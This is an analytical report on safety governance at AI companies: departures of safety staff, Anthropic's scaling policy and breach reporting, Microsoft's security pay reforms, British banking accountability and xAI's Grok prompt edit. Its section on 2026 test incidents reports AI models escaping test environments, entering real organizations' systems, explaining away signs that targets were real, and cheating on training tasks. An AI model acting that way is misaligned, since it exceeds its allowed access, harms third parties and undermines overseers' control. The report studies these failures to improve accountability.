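Accounts from Leike and other former employees support the view that people left because OpenAI was overruling safety concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders. Infobae reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 over what he called a broken culture. Anthropic has had a similar departure. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team there, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most".

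Other moves look like ordinary job changes in a rich industry. Candela wanted to build things again. Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Leike had left OpenAI for Anthropic, which hired him within weeks to lead a new team, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered that summer's safety departures alongside those of executives who did not work on safety, including the head of revenue.

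Madry is the clearest case of someone who left OpenAI for reasons other than losing an argument. He quit in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October, in a post quoted by La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he announced his return, saying that AI had since entered "a different regime" of progress. He would work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety problems this raised. Altman said OpenAI had asked Madry to return.

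Both explanations can be true of the same person. A researcher who loses an argument about safety can have a new job within weeks if the job market is strong, but might stay and say nothing if it is weak. So a company with low turnover could still be ignoring its safety staff. Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret, at least before May 2024, because until then people who criticized OpenAI risked losing their shares under its exit contracts. Dismissals need to be counted separately from resignations. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, a charge they dispute.

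There are hardly any good figures on retention. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most tasks, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. This loss of nearly half is one former employee's estimate, and there is no matching figure for OpenAI's other researchers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published retention rates for their safety staff.

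Even a reliable departure rate could mislead, because it doesn't show whether the people who left had been overruled or refused resources. A hypothetical lab might lose 20 of its 100 safety researchers in a year, the same 20 per cent rate as its other researchers. Suppose the lab had turned down 20 of the 100 when they objected to a launch or asked for computing power. If 12 of those 20 left, compared with 8 of the other 80, the departure rates would be 60 per cent and 10 per cent. An investigator would need the dates of the refusals and resignations to see this difference.

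It would also help to know where people went. Someone who takes a pay cut to do the same safety work at a non-profit was probably unhappy with the conditions at OpenAI, while someone who leaves to found a software company may simply have wanted to start a business. The most direct evidence would come from comparing how often OpenAI approves requests for computing power from safety teams and from other teams. If safety teams are turned down far more often, they are losing internal arguments over resources, even if nobody resigns.

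### How many people work on safety

Companies are no more open about how many safety staff they have. The main labs declined to give numbers to a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, who then got an estimate from Glass.ai, a London firm that collects business information, and published it in March 2026 in a column carried by Mint. Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

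Glass.ai produced the figure by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It defined safety broadly, including security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health as well as alignment. It also counted some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary research fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. These choices would inflate the total, though the search would also miss anyone who doesn't describe their work online. The columnist called the figure a rough approximation that probably left out some relevant staff.

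OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low and again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not respond. Anthropic gave the most specific answer, saying that all its key teams worked on safety and that the estimate of 119 people materially understated how many worked on reducing risk as their day job.

This is a fair objection to the method. If 300 engineers each spend a third of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 full-time specialists, and a search for safety jobs might find none of them. But that third is the easiest part of an engineer's week to cut when a launch is late, and her manager normally wants the launch. Spreading safety across teams gives more people ownership of risk in the Code's sense, but does nothing for monitoring or assurance. The labs could answer the column by publishing the total hours spent on safety and the number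 of people who can criticize a model and don't work for the people building it.

### Who is qualified to do the work

The size of a safety team doesn't show how competent its members are. The EU Code's appendix on model evaluation asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A team testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs someone who understands biology and someone who can tell whether the model failed a task or refused it. The appendix's examples of a suitable background are a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, having developed a recognized method for evaluating it, or three years' work in a relevant field.

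Under the same appendix, companies must give these teams adequate access to the model, information, computing power, engineering support and time. The drafters suggest at least 20 working days for most risks. With only four days, even a qualified evaluator may find less than an average one would in that time. The suggested minimum is hard to reconcile with the ever shorter release cycles Chen describes.

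When OpenAI advertised for Superalignment in 2023, it wanted excellent machine-learning researchers and engineers, "even if they're not already working on alignment". This makes sense if controlling AI is mainly a machine-learning problem, as the company argued. It also means that safety teams recruit from the same people who could be making models more powerful, which helps to explain a salary of $550,000. Staff can also move from safety work to making models more capable, as Madry did when he went from testing dangers to improving reasoning.

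Fellowships give people without that record a way to join. A fellow typically spends several months on a research project supervised by the company's staff, and the company sees the results before deciding whether to offer a permanent job. A biologist or security specialist can use the time to learn how to test models, and the fellowship costs the company much less than a bad hire. But a fellow hoping for a job offer has an obvious reason not to report that the company's new model is dangerous, so a permanent employee should be in charge of any evaluation that could delay a launch.

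### Whether to take the job at all

Some people who worry about AI think nobody who shares that worry should work at these companies. Their main argument is that most jobs there speed up the development of more powerful systems, which leaves less time to make them safe. Safety work can do this too. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want, but it also made the models much better products. Critics add that large shareholdings and colleagues' opinions gradually change which risks employees consider acceptable.

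The main argument for taking a safety job at OpenAI is that some of the work can't easily be done elsewhere. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent research, it said that frontier labs are in a unique position to do alignment research that depends on advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue other approaches. A company also needs someone inside to run its tests, and if careful people refuse, it will hire less careful ones. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that wants a particular person usually expects them to do the job better than the next candidate. If the job is harmful, hiring them makes the harm worse.

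Two people at Anthropic with similar beliefs made different decisions about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has stayed, though La Nación reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. They may still agree about which jobs are worth doing, because Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to make them controllable. The case against working at a lab is much stronger for the first kind of job.

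The case for taking the second kind of job depends on the company providing the access and computing power that are supposed to justify it. The Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise, and still couldn't get the chips it asked for. Anyone considering such a job has reason to ask how much computing power the team will have in its first year, who can take it away, and whether the last person to object to a launch still works there.

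## Anthropic's scaling policy: a named officer and a channel for reporting breaches

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written down more than most of its competitors about what employees can do if they think the company is breaking its own safety rules. It first published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The current version, the ninth, took effect on 8 July 2026.

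### Who decides

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

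The board normally hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Both receive the report and the internal criticism of it.

The board and the Trust must approve the report only when Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to what competitors are already doing. It makes sense to require extra approval in this case, since "our competitors are doing it anyway" is a very tempting argument for a company under commercial pressure. But if the chief executive and the officer conclude that the risk is low, they don't need the approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, points out that the reports also let Anthropic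 signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptable even while it proceeds.

The officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, reviews major contracts and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy, receives reports of breaches and proposes changes. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024. Someone that senior can win arguments about computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team mostly couldn't. However, in the arrangement that the EU Code presumes sufficient, the monitor isn't responsible for research. The policy also doesn't specify who can remove the officer, or what happens if the officer does the job badly.

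### One suspected breach, step by step

An August Risk Report might describe a monitor that watches what AI agents do inside the company. In October, an engineer might notice that another team had switched it off for its own agents three weeks earlier because it slowed them down.

This may not be a breach. Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report in place or to track and report noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report. So the team may have been free to switch the monitor off as long as someone tracked the change, but the engineer can't find any record of it.

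She can ask about a possible violation without filing a report. Anthropic (2026) describes this option in a log of changes to its policy, and it comes from a separate document on reporting and retaliation, revised in February 2026. If she files a report, she can give her name or stay anonymous, and she can send it to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised a way to notify the officer anonymously, so the choice of recipient is an improvement. If she suspects that the officer approved the switch-off, at least one of the recipients has to be a member of the board.

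Anthropic must then investigate promptly and document what it finds. The policy sets no deadline and doesn't specify who investigates. The officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and so could conclude that three weeks without a monitor on one team was not noteworthy. Going to the other executive might not help her, because the investigators might still rely on the officer's interpretation.

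If the investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic has to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could range from switching the monitor back on to dismissing someone. That flexibility suits a just culture. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public.

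Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Anonymity may give little protection to an employee who reports that a monitor was off if only four people could have noticed. She would also have to rely on the company that might retaliate to keep its promise.

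The quarterly updates are probably the most useful part of this process. If the company dismissed six reports in a row based on the officer's interpretation of the policy, a director could see that and ask why. But Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing how many reports it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the channel.

According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's and Meta's AI policies did not specify where an engineer could report a suspected breach, and neither company had an equivalent of Anthropic's officer.

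### What the first year's review found

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and published four shortfalls:

| What the policy called for | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Anthropic extended the interval to six months |
| Use certain tasks to test how well a model works by itself | Anthropic used different tasks without changing the policy, which arguably required a change | Anthropic clarified the wording |
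| Get the best performance out of a model during tests | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step | Anthropic began tracking these gaps |
| Show that a model could be scaled up sixfold before becoming dangerous | Tests in one area were not designed to show this | Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It named nobody as responsible and did not report disciplining anyone, which seems right for a test that finished three days late. Few companies publish lapses this small, and being willing to do so is part of what James Reason meant by a reporting culture.

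However, Anthropic responded to three of the four breaches by changing the rule. It may have been right to. For example, it found that testing every three months made teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving their methods. But the same company broke the rules, judged how much the breaches mattered and rewrote the rules. The policy now requires an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year, which would at least give someone else a say in how much a breach matters.

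### The pledge to pause

Before version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this as a general commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

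The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

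That leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when neither commitment applies, and an April revision made it clearer that it is free to do so, but this is much weaker than a duty to pause.

Version 3.0 kept the officer, the reporting channel and the joint decision with the chief executive. It added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. Another revision in April gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July revision limited internal access to the reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the complete Risk Report, but now Anthropic only has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the others get a lightly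 redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, but the change means fewer employees can notice that a report leaves something out.

### Can a company be held to a rule it can rewrite?

The chief executive and the officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and they propose changes to the policy. Changes need the approval of the board, which must first consult the Trust, but the Trust cannot veto them. Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

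Suppose a test on Monday shows that a new model needs a safeguard that would take four months to build. On Wednesday the two executives propose removing the requirement, on Friday the board agrees, and the following week the company releases the model without the safeguard. Nobody has broken the policy, so an employee who reported the missing safeguard as a breach would be wrong, and an auditor checking compliance with the current text would find no violation.

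Critics can point to a milder version of this in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to apply its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The security part of the standard had explicitly excluded only the threat from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal the model, and it activated the standard later that month. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. This is plausible, but because the change came before activation, Anthropic did not have to show that it could meet the broader standard.

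Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for cutting back its commitments in version 3.0. One was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available by the end. Another reason was that one company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

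Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but chose to admit the problem before reaching those levels. The old policy worked better where the safeguards were achievable. For example, the ASL-3 standard pushed the company to build more accurate filters for dangerous content. Rigid rules can also have drawbacks, because staff who think a rule is pointless tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

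These are good reasons to think the original pledge was badly designed, and openly rewriting it is much better than quietly missing its requirements. But they don't justify letting the people who must follow the rule propose its replacement, or letting a weaker rule take effect immediately. Anthropic could keep most of its flexibility and still apply the old rule to any model it had already trained when the change was approved. It could also require the Trust's consent to any change that weakens a safeguard.

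Outside reviewers provide another check, because they can disagree in public about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

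METR's reviewers have worked under different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Five days before their review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", but the three reviewers did not have it because they had taken on their work earlier. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement goes well beyond the policy, which requires a full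 outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or if the Trust asks for one.

### The test incidents of 2026

Anthropic discovered its most serious published failures because a competitor disclosed a similar one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations. In the worst case, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest incidents dated from April.

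Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and found all three incidents by the second. On 27 July it notified the organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it had used, and it published its account three days later. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic acknowledged that either company might have prevented the incidents by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests while they ran, and that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

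A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more critical. It attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", because the company had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly and had few other defences. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the records afterwards. The paper also faulted the models for explaining away signs that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

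Anthropic paused the hacking tests that outside partners ran on unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones too. It also stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on set tasks, for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic resumed the outside tests after asking its partners to follow new rules, such as cutting off internet access by default and verifying this before every evaluation. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer.

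The August account also describes how Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic began this in early April because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, not in response to the incidents. Researchers who had been training models also joined, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

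This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up product work for security. But Anthropic largely overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those involving outside firms, and the first break-ins happened the month the effort began. In a related problem that spring, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could cheat on, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms and those flawed tasks stayed in use.

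Neither account identifies anyone as accountable. In July Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", a software engineering practice in which a review looks for faults in the system rather than for a culprit. This is a reasonable way to treat an engineer who misunderstood a network setting. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

In a blameless review, investigators can still identify the executive responsible for tests run with outside firms and ask that person why, between April and July, nobody checked the connection. Anthropic may have asked these questions internally, but neither account mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer or discusses whether the incidents breached the policy. Anthropic said it planned an independent review by METR, with access to all the transcripts. The transcripts would show what the models did,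 but METR would also need to interview managers and see the agreement with Irregular to find out who should have checked the connection.

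## Microsoft's security reforms and British bank rules: pay, appraisal and personal liability

Anthropic's accounts of its 2026 test incidents don't name an executive who had to answer for them. By contrast, Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to cybersecurity after hackers read US officials' email, and British regulators can fine a bank's senior managers personally. Both examples come from outside AI model safety. Microsoft's rules concern the security of its own systems and products, and Britain wrote its banking rules after the financial crisis.

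### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

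The hackers had stolen a signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked. The forged tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use them for company and government accounts too.

Some of this resulted from Microsoft's deliberate choices. It stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and then failed to prioritize an automatic system for replacing them. Other cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. The State Department discovered the break-in using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.

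In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of the theft. It soon realized it had no evidence for a central part, but didn't correct the explanation for six months and told the Board that the errors were "not material". It issued a correction in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it, and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with dates, hold leaders at all levels accountable for carrying it out, and consider delaying new features in the meantime. In 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, had told all staff to choose security over features. The Board found that the company had drifted from that instruction.

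### How much pay depends on security

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in written testimony that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised (Smith 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). In a follow-up letter quoted by GeekWire, he said that from July 2024 one-third of the "individual performance element" of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on security. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reported that a committee of Microsoft's board judges each executive's work and considers the opinion of an independent third party, which Microsoft did not name. The rule covers the company's 16 most senior people, according to Government Technology's *Congress Probes Microsoft on Exchange Breach, Cyber Failures*.

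The share is much smaller than one-third of anyone's pay. Microsoft set out the details in its October 2025 statement to shareholders. For Satya Nadella, the chief executive, individual performance determines 30 per cent of the cash bonus, so security determines 10 per cent. For the other top executives the shares are half and about a sixth. Nadella's target pay for the year to June 2025 breaks down like this:

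| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus for financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | The directors' judgement of his work on security |
| Rest of the bonus | $1.5 million | Products, customers and culture |
| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth and returns to shareholders |

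The directors gave him 140 per cent for security, out of a possible 200, which made that part worth $1.05 million. His total pay was more than $96 million, so a score of zero would have cost him about 1 per cent of it. The shares matter far more to his pay, and security has no direct effect on them. An earlier share award, covering July 2022 to June 2025, paid out at 162 per cent of its target. That period included the Chinese break-in and a Russian one that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

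The directors justified the 140 per cent partly by effort, including the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, and also cited progress in protecting logins and detecting threats. Microsoft did not publish a separate security score for the other four executives whose pay it disclosed, so shareholders can't tell whether poor security work reduced any of their pay.

The largest known penalty was voluntary. Nadella asked the directors to reduce his 2024 bonus, citing his personal accountability for security, and received about half of what he would otherwise have got. The bonus was $5.2 million that year and $9.56 million the next, as GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reported. Even in the year of the cut his total pay was $79.1 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*

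Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* describes a "Security Core Priority" that is now part of ordinary employees' appraisals. Employees discuss their security work with their manager, and Smith promised in his testimony that it would be "considered in every employee's annual bonus and compensation" (quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions*). But Government Technology reported from the hearing that the average employee's pay would not be specifically tied to security. Managers probably take security work into account without giving it a fixed weight. An engineer who delays a feature to fix a flaw can at least ask for credit, though often the manager who decides is the one who wanted the feature.

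Smith told Congress that he wanted every employee to "look for problems, find problems, report problems", according to Cybersecurity Dive. On the day of the hearing, ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, said he had warned for years about a flaw that Russian hackers later exploited. A new heading in Harris's appraisal would have changed little, because he had already reported the problem. His managers' appraisals needed to cover how they handled his warning.

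### Two years of results

Microsoft runs these reforms through its Secure Future Initiative, announced in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that strong protection against stolen passwords now covers 99.97 per cent of user-device combinations, and that more than 99 per cent of full-time employees completed mandatory training. The company also has deputy security chiefs and a central register of risks, which should make it easier to find out who was responsible for an old key.

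Progress on the programme's own goals is less complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were nearly finished and twelve with significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If the list still had 28 objectives, the other ten had not made what Microsoft considered significant progress.

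Microsoft reported these figures itself, and training rates are the easiest of them to raise. The company would find it harder to show that an engineer can now stop a launch. The Board can't follow up, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

Serious problems have continued. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organizations including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft had issued a fix that month, but it was incomplete. The attacks began about a week after the end of the financial year for which Nadella scored 140 per cent, so they belonged to the next year's assessment.

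That same month, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that Microsoft's login system accepted certain tokens without checking them properly. He could have used them to take control of almost any customer's accounts. This near miss was uncomfortably similar to the 2023 failure, but an outsider felt able to report it and Microsoft fixed the flaw within days. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Neither incident shows whether Microsoft would have done worse without the reforms.

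### How Britain makes bankers answer

At the 2024 hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that Microsoft should be able to take back security bonuses, since flaws may come to light only years later. In the case of the 2023 breach, Microsoft stopped replacing its keys in 2021 and had paid two years of bonuses by the time anyone noticed the consequences.

British banks already work under similar rules. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry.

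Regulators must approve a bank's senior managers before they start work. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person is in charge of, and the bank must show how the statements fit together without gaps. The bank must also certify every year that staff below them who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic rules of conduct, such as acting with integrity and due care, apply to nearly everyone at the bank.

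If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who took sensible precautions and was unlucky should therefore escape punishment, as under a just culture. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the regime began.

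Separate pay rules required banks, from 2016, to hold back a large part of senior managers' bonuses, with the last payments made after seven years. Banks can cancel the unpaid part if misconduct or a serious failure of risk management emerges. They must also be able to claw back money already paid, for at least seven years after the award and up to ten if an investigation is under way. In 2025 regulators shortened the seven-year wait to four years.

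Regulators have rarely fined senior managers under the regime, but two of the fines are especially relevant to AI companies. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about someone the bank had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 but let him keep his job.

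The other case concerned Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined him £81,620 in 2023 because he had not done enough to check the main supplier's assurance that it was ready. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding about who had secured a test environment. An investigator applying the British rules would start with the statement of responsibilities of the executive in charge of outside testing.

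Official reviews have found some change in behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual conduct. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority found that senior managers took their accountability seriously, but that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. This evidence comes largely from the people the rules apply to, who have little reason to tell their regulator that nothing has changed. The regime also produces a lot of paperwork, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed to halve the burden.

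### When a safety bonus rewards concealment

Paying people for safety can make them hide problems. Suppose a lab offers its head of research a $200,000 bonus, of which $60,000 depends on finishing the year with every safety test completed and no serious failure. In November she discovers a mistake in one test, which means that a model released in June was never properly checked.

If she reports the mistake, she loses the $60,000. If she says nothing, there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that someone else finds out before the lab pays her in January, so her expected loss is only $6,000. She is therefore $54,000 better off keeping quiet, while the customers are still using an unchecked model.

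Deferring the bonus changes this calculation. Suppose the lab holds back her whole bonus for five years and cancels it if she is found to have concealed a failure. If the chance of discovery over those five years is 40 per cent, hiding the mistake costs her $80,000 on average, more than the $60,000 she would lose by reporting it. But if she puts the chance below 30 per cent, she still does better by keeping quiet.

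A better remedy is for the lab to make the $60,000 depend on whether she reports any failure within a week and repairs it promptly. She then loses no money by reporting a failure, so hiding one isn't worth even a small risk of discovery. American aviation uses a similar incentive without payment. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty for it.

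If the lab paid for each report, staff would file trivial ones, so someone outside the manager's team, such as the head of internal audit, should judge whether the reports were useful. The lab should also be able to cut the manager's pay if she caused the failure recklessly, or she could avoid any penalty by confessing. Tying a whole team's bonus to a clean record is probably worse than tying one manager's, because then the person who speaks up costs all their colleagues money.

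Tying pay to safety can also fail if the company chooses the wrong measure. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its overall rate of injuries and their potential severity. It paid executives safety bonuses, which they donated to the victims' families after public criticism.

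Microsoft avoids the crudest form of this problem because its directors use judgement instead of counting incidents. The possible indicators include identifying risks, so an executive whose team finds a serious flaw could score well. The outside opinion matters because the score depends on what the directors hear.

### What an AI developer could borrow

Microsoft also develops AI models and has signed the EU Code, which lists the right incentives for people who assess risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Nadella's bonus includes a small link to AI safety. Under culture, which was worth 10 per cent of the bonus, the directors credited him with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". This was one of several items, alongside clean water and recycling, and diffusion means spreading a product, which is a different goal from testing it. The bonus could include a separate score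 for dangerous model capabilities, as it already does for security.

A bonus of this size would be a weak incentive at a young AI company, where shares can be worth many times an executive's salary. Deferring part of the shares would be a stronger one. The terms for cancelling deferred shares would need to be narrow, and an independent committee should apply them, because a company that can cancel shares can also use that power to enforce silence, as OpenAI did with its exit contracts.

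The British regime could do more, because it gives an outsider the power to judge. If the head of product in the invented lab launched despite the risk officer's report, and criminals then used the model to break into a hospital, EU regulators could fine the company. Under a British-style regime, they could also ask what she personally did after reading the report, and it would be a poor answer to say that she thought few customers would bother to try.

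Regulators would struggle to decide which steps were reasonable. Bank supervisors can compare a manager with many others who have done the same job, whereas AI companies are still arguing about which tests work. A regulator might use hindsight to punish a careful executive, or accept extensive paperwork as proof of care. Personal liability could also scare good people away from safety jobs, especially if it fell on a risk officer who can't veto a launch, so it should fall first on the executives who can.

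## xAI's unauthorized changes to Grok: blaming a person or fixing a control

At TSB, regulators fined a senior executive for not checking whether a new computer system was ready. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice traced a failure of its chatbot, Grok, to one employee in 2025 and named no manager who should have prevented it.

Grok has its own website and replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Both failures involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. An engineer can edit this text without retraining the model, and the edit can affect every user within minutes.

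### Three failures in five months

In February 2025, users noticed that someone had told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and for a time Grok refused to use them. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change, according to Fortune (2025). He said it was made without permission by an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it after users complained, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

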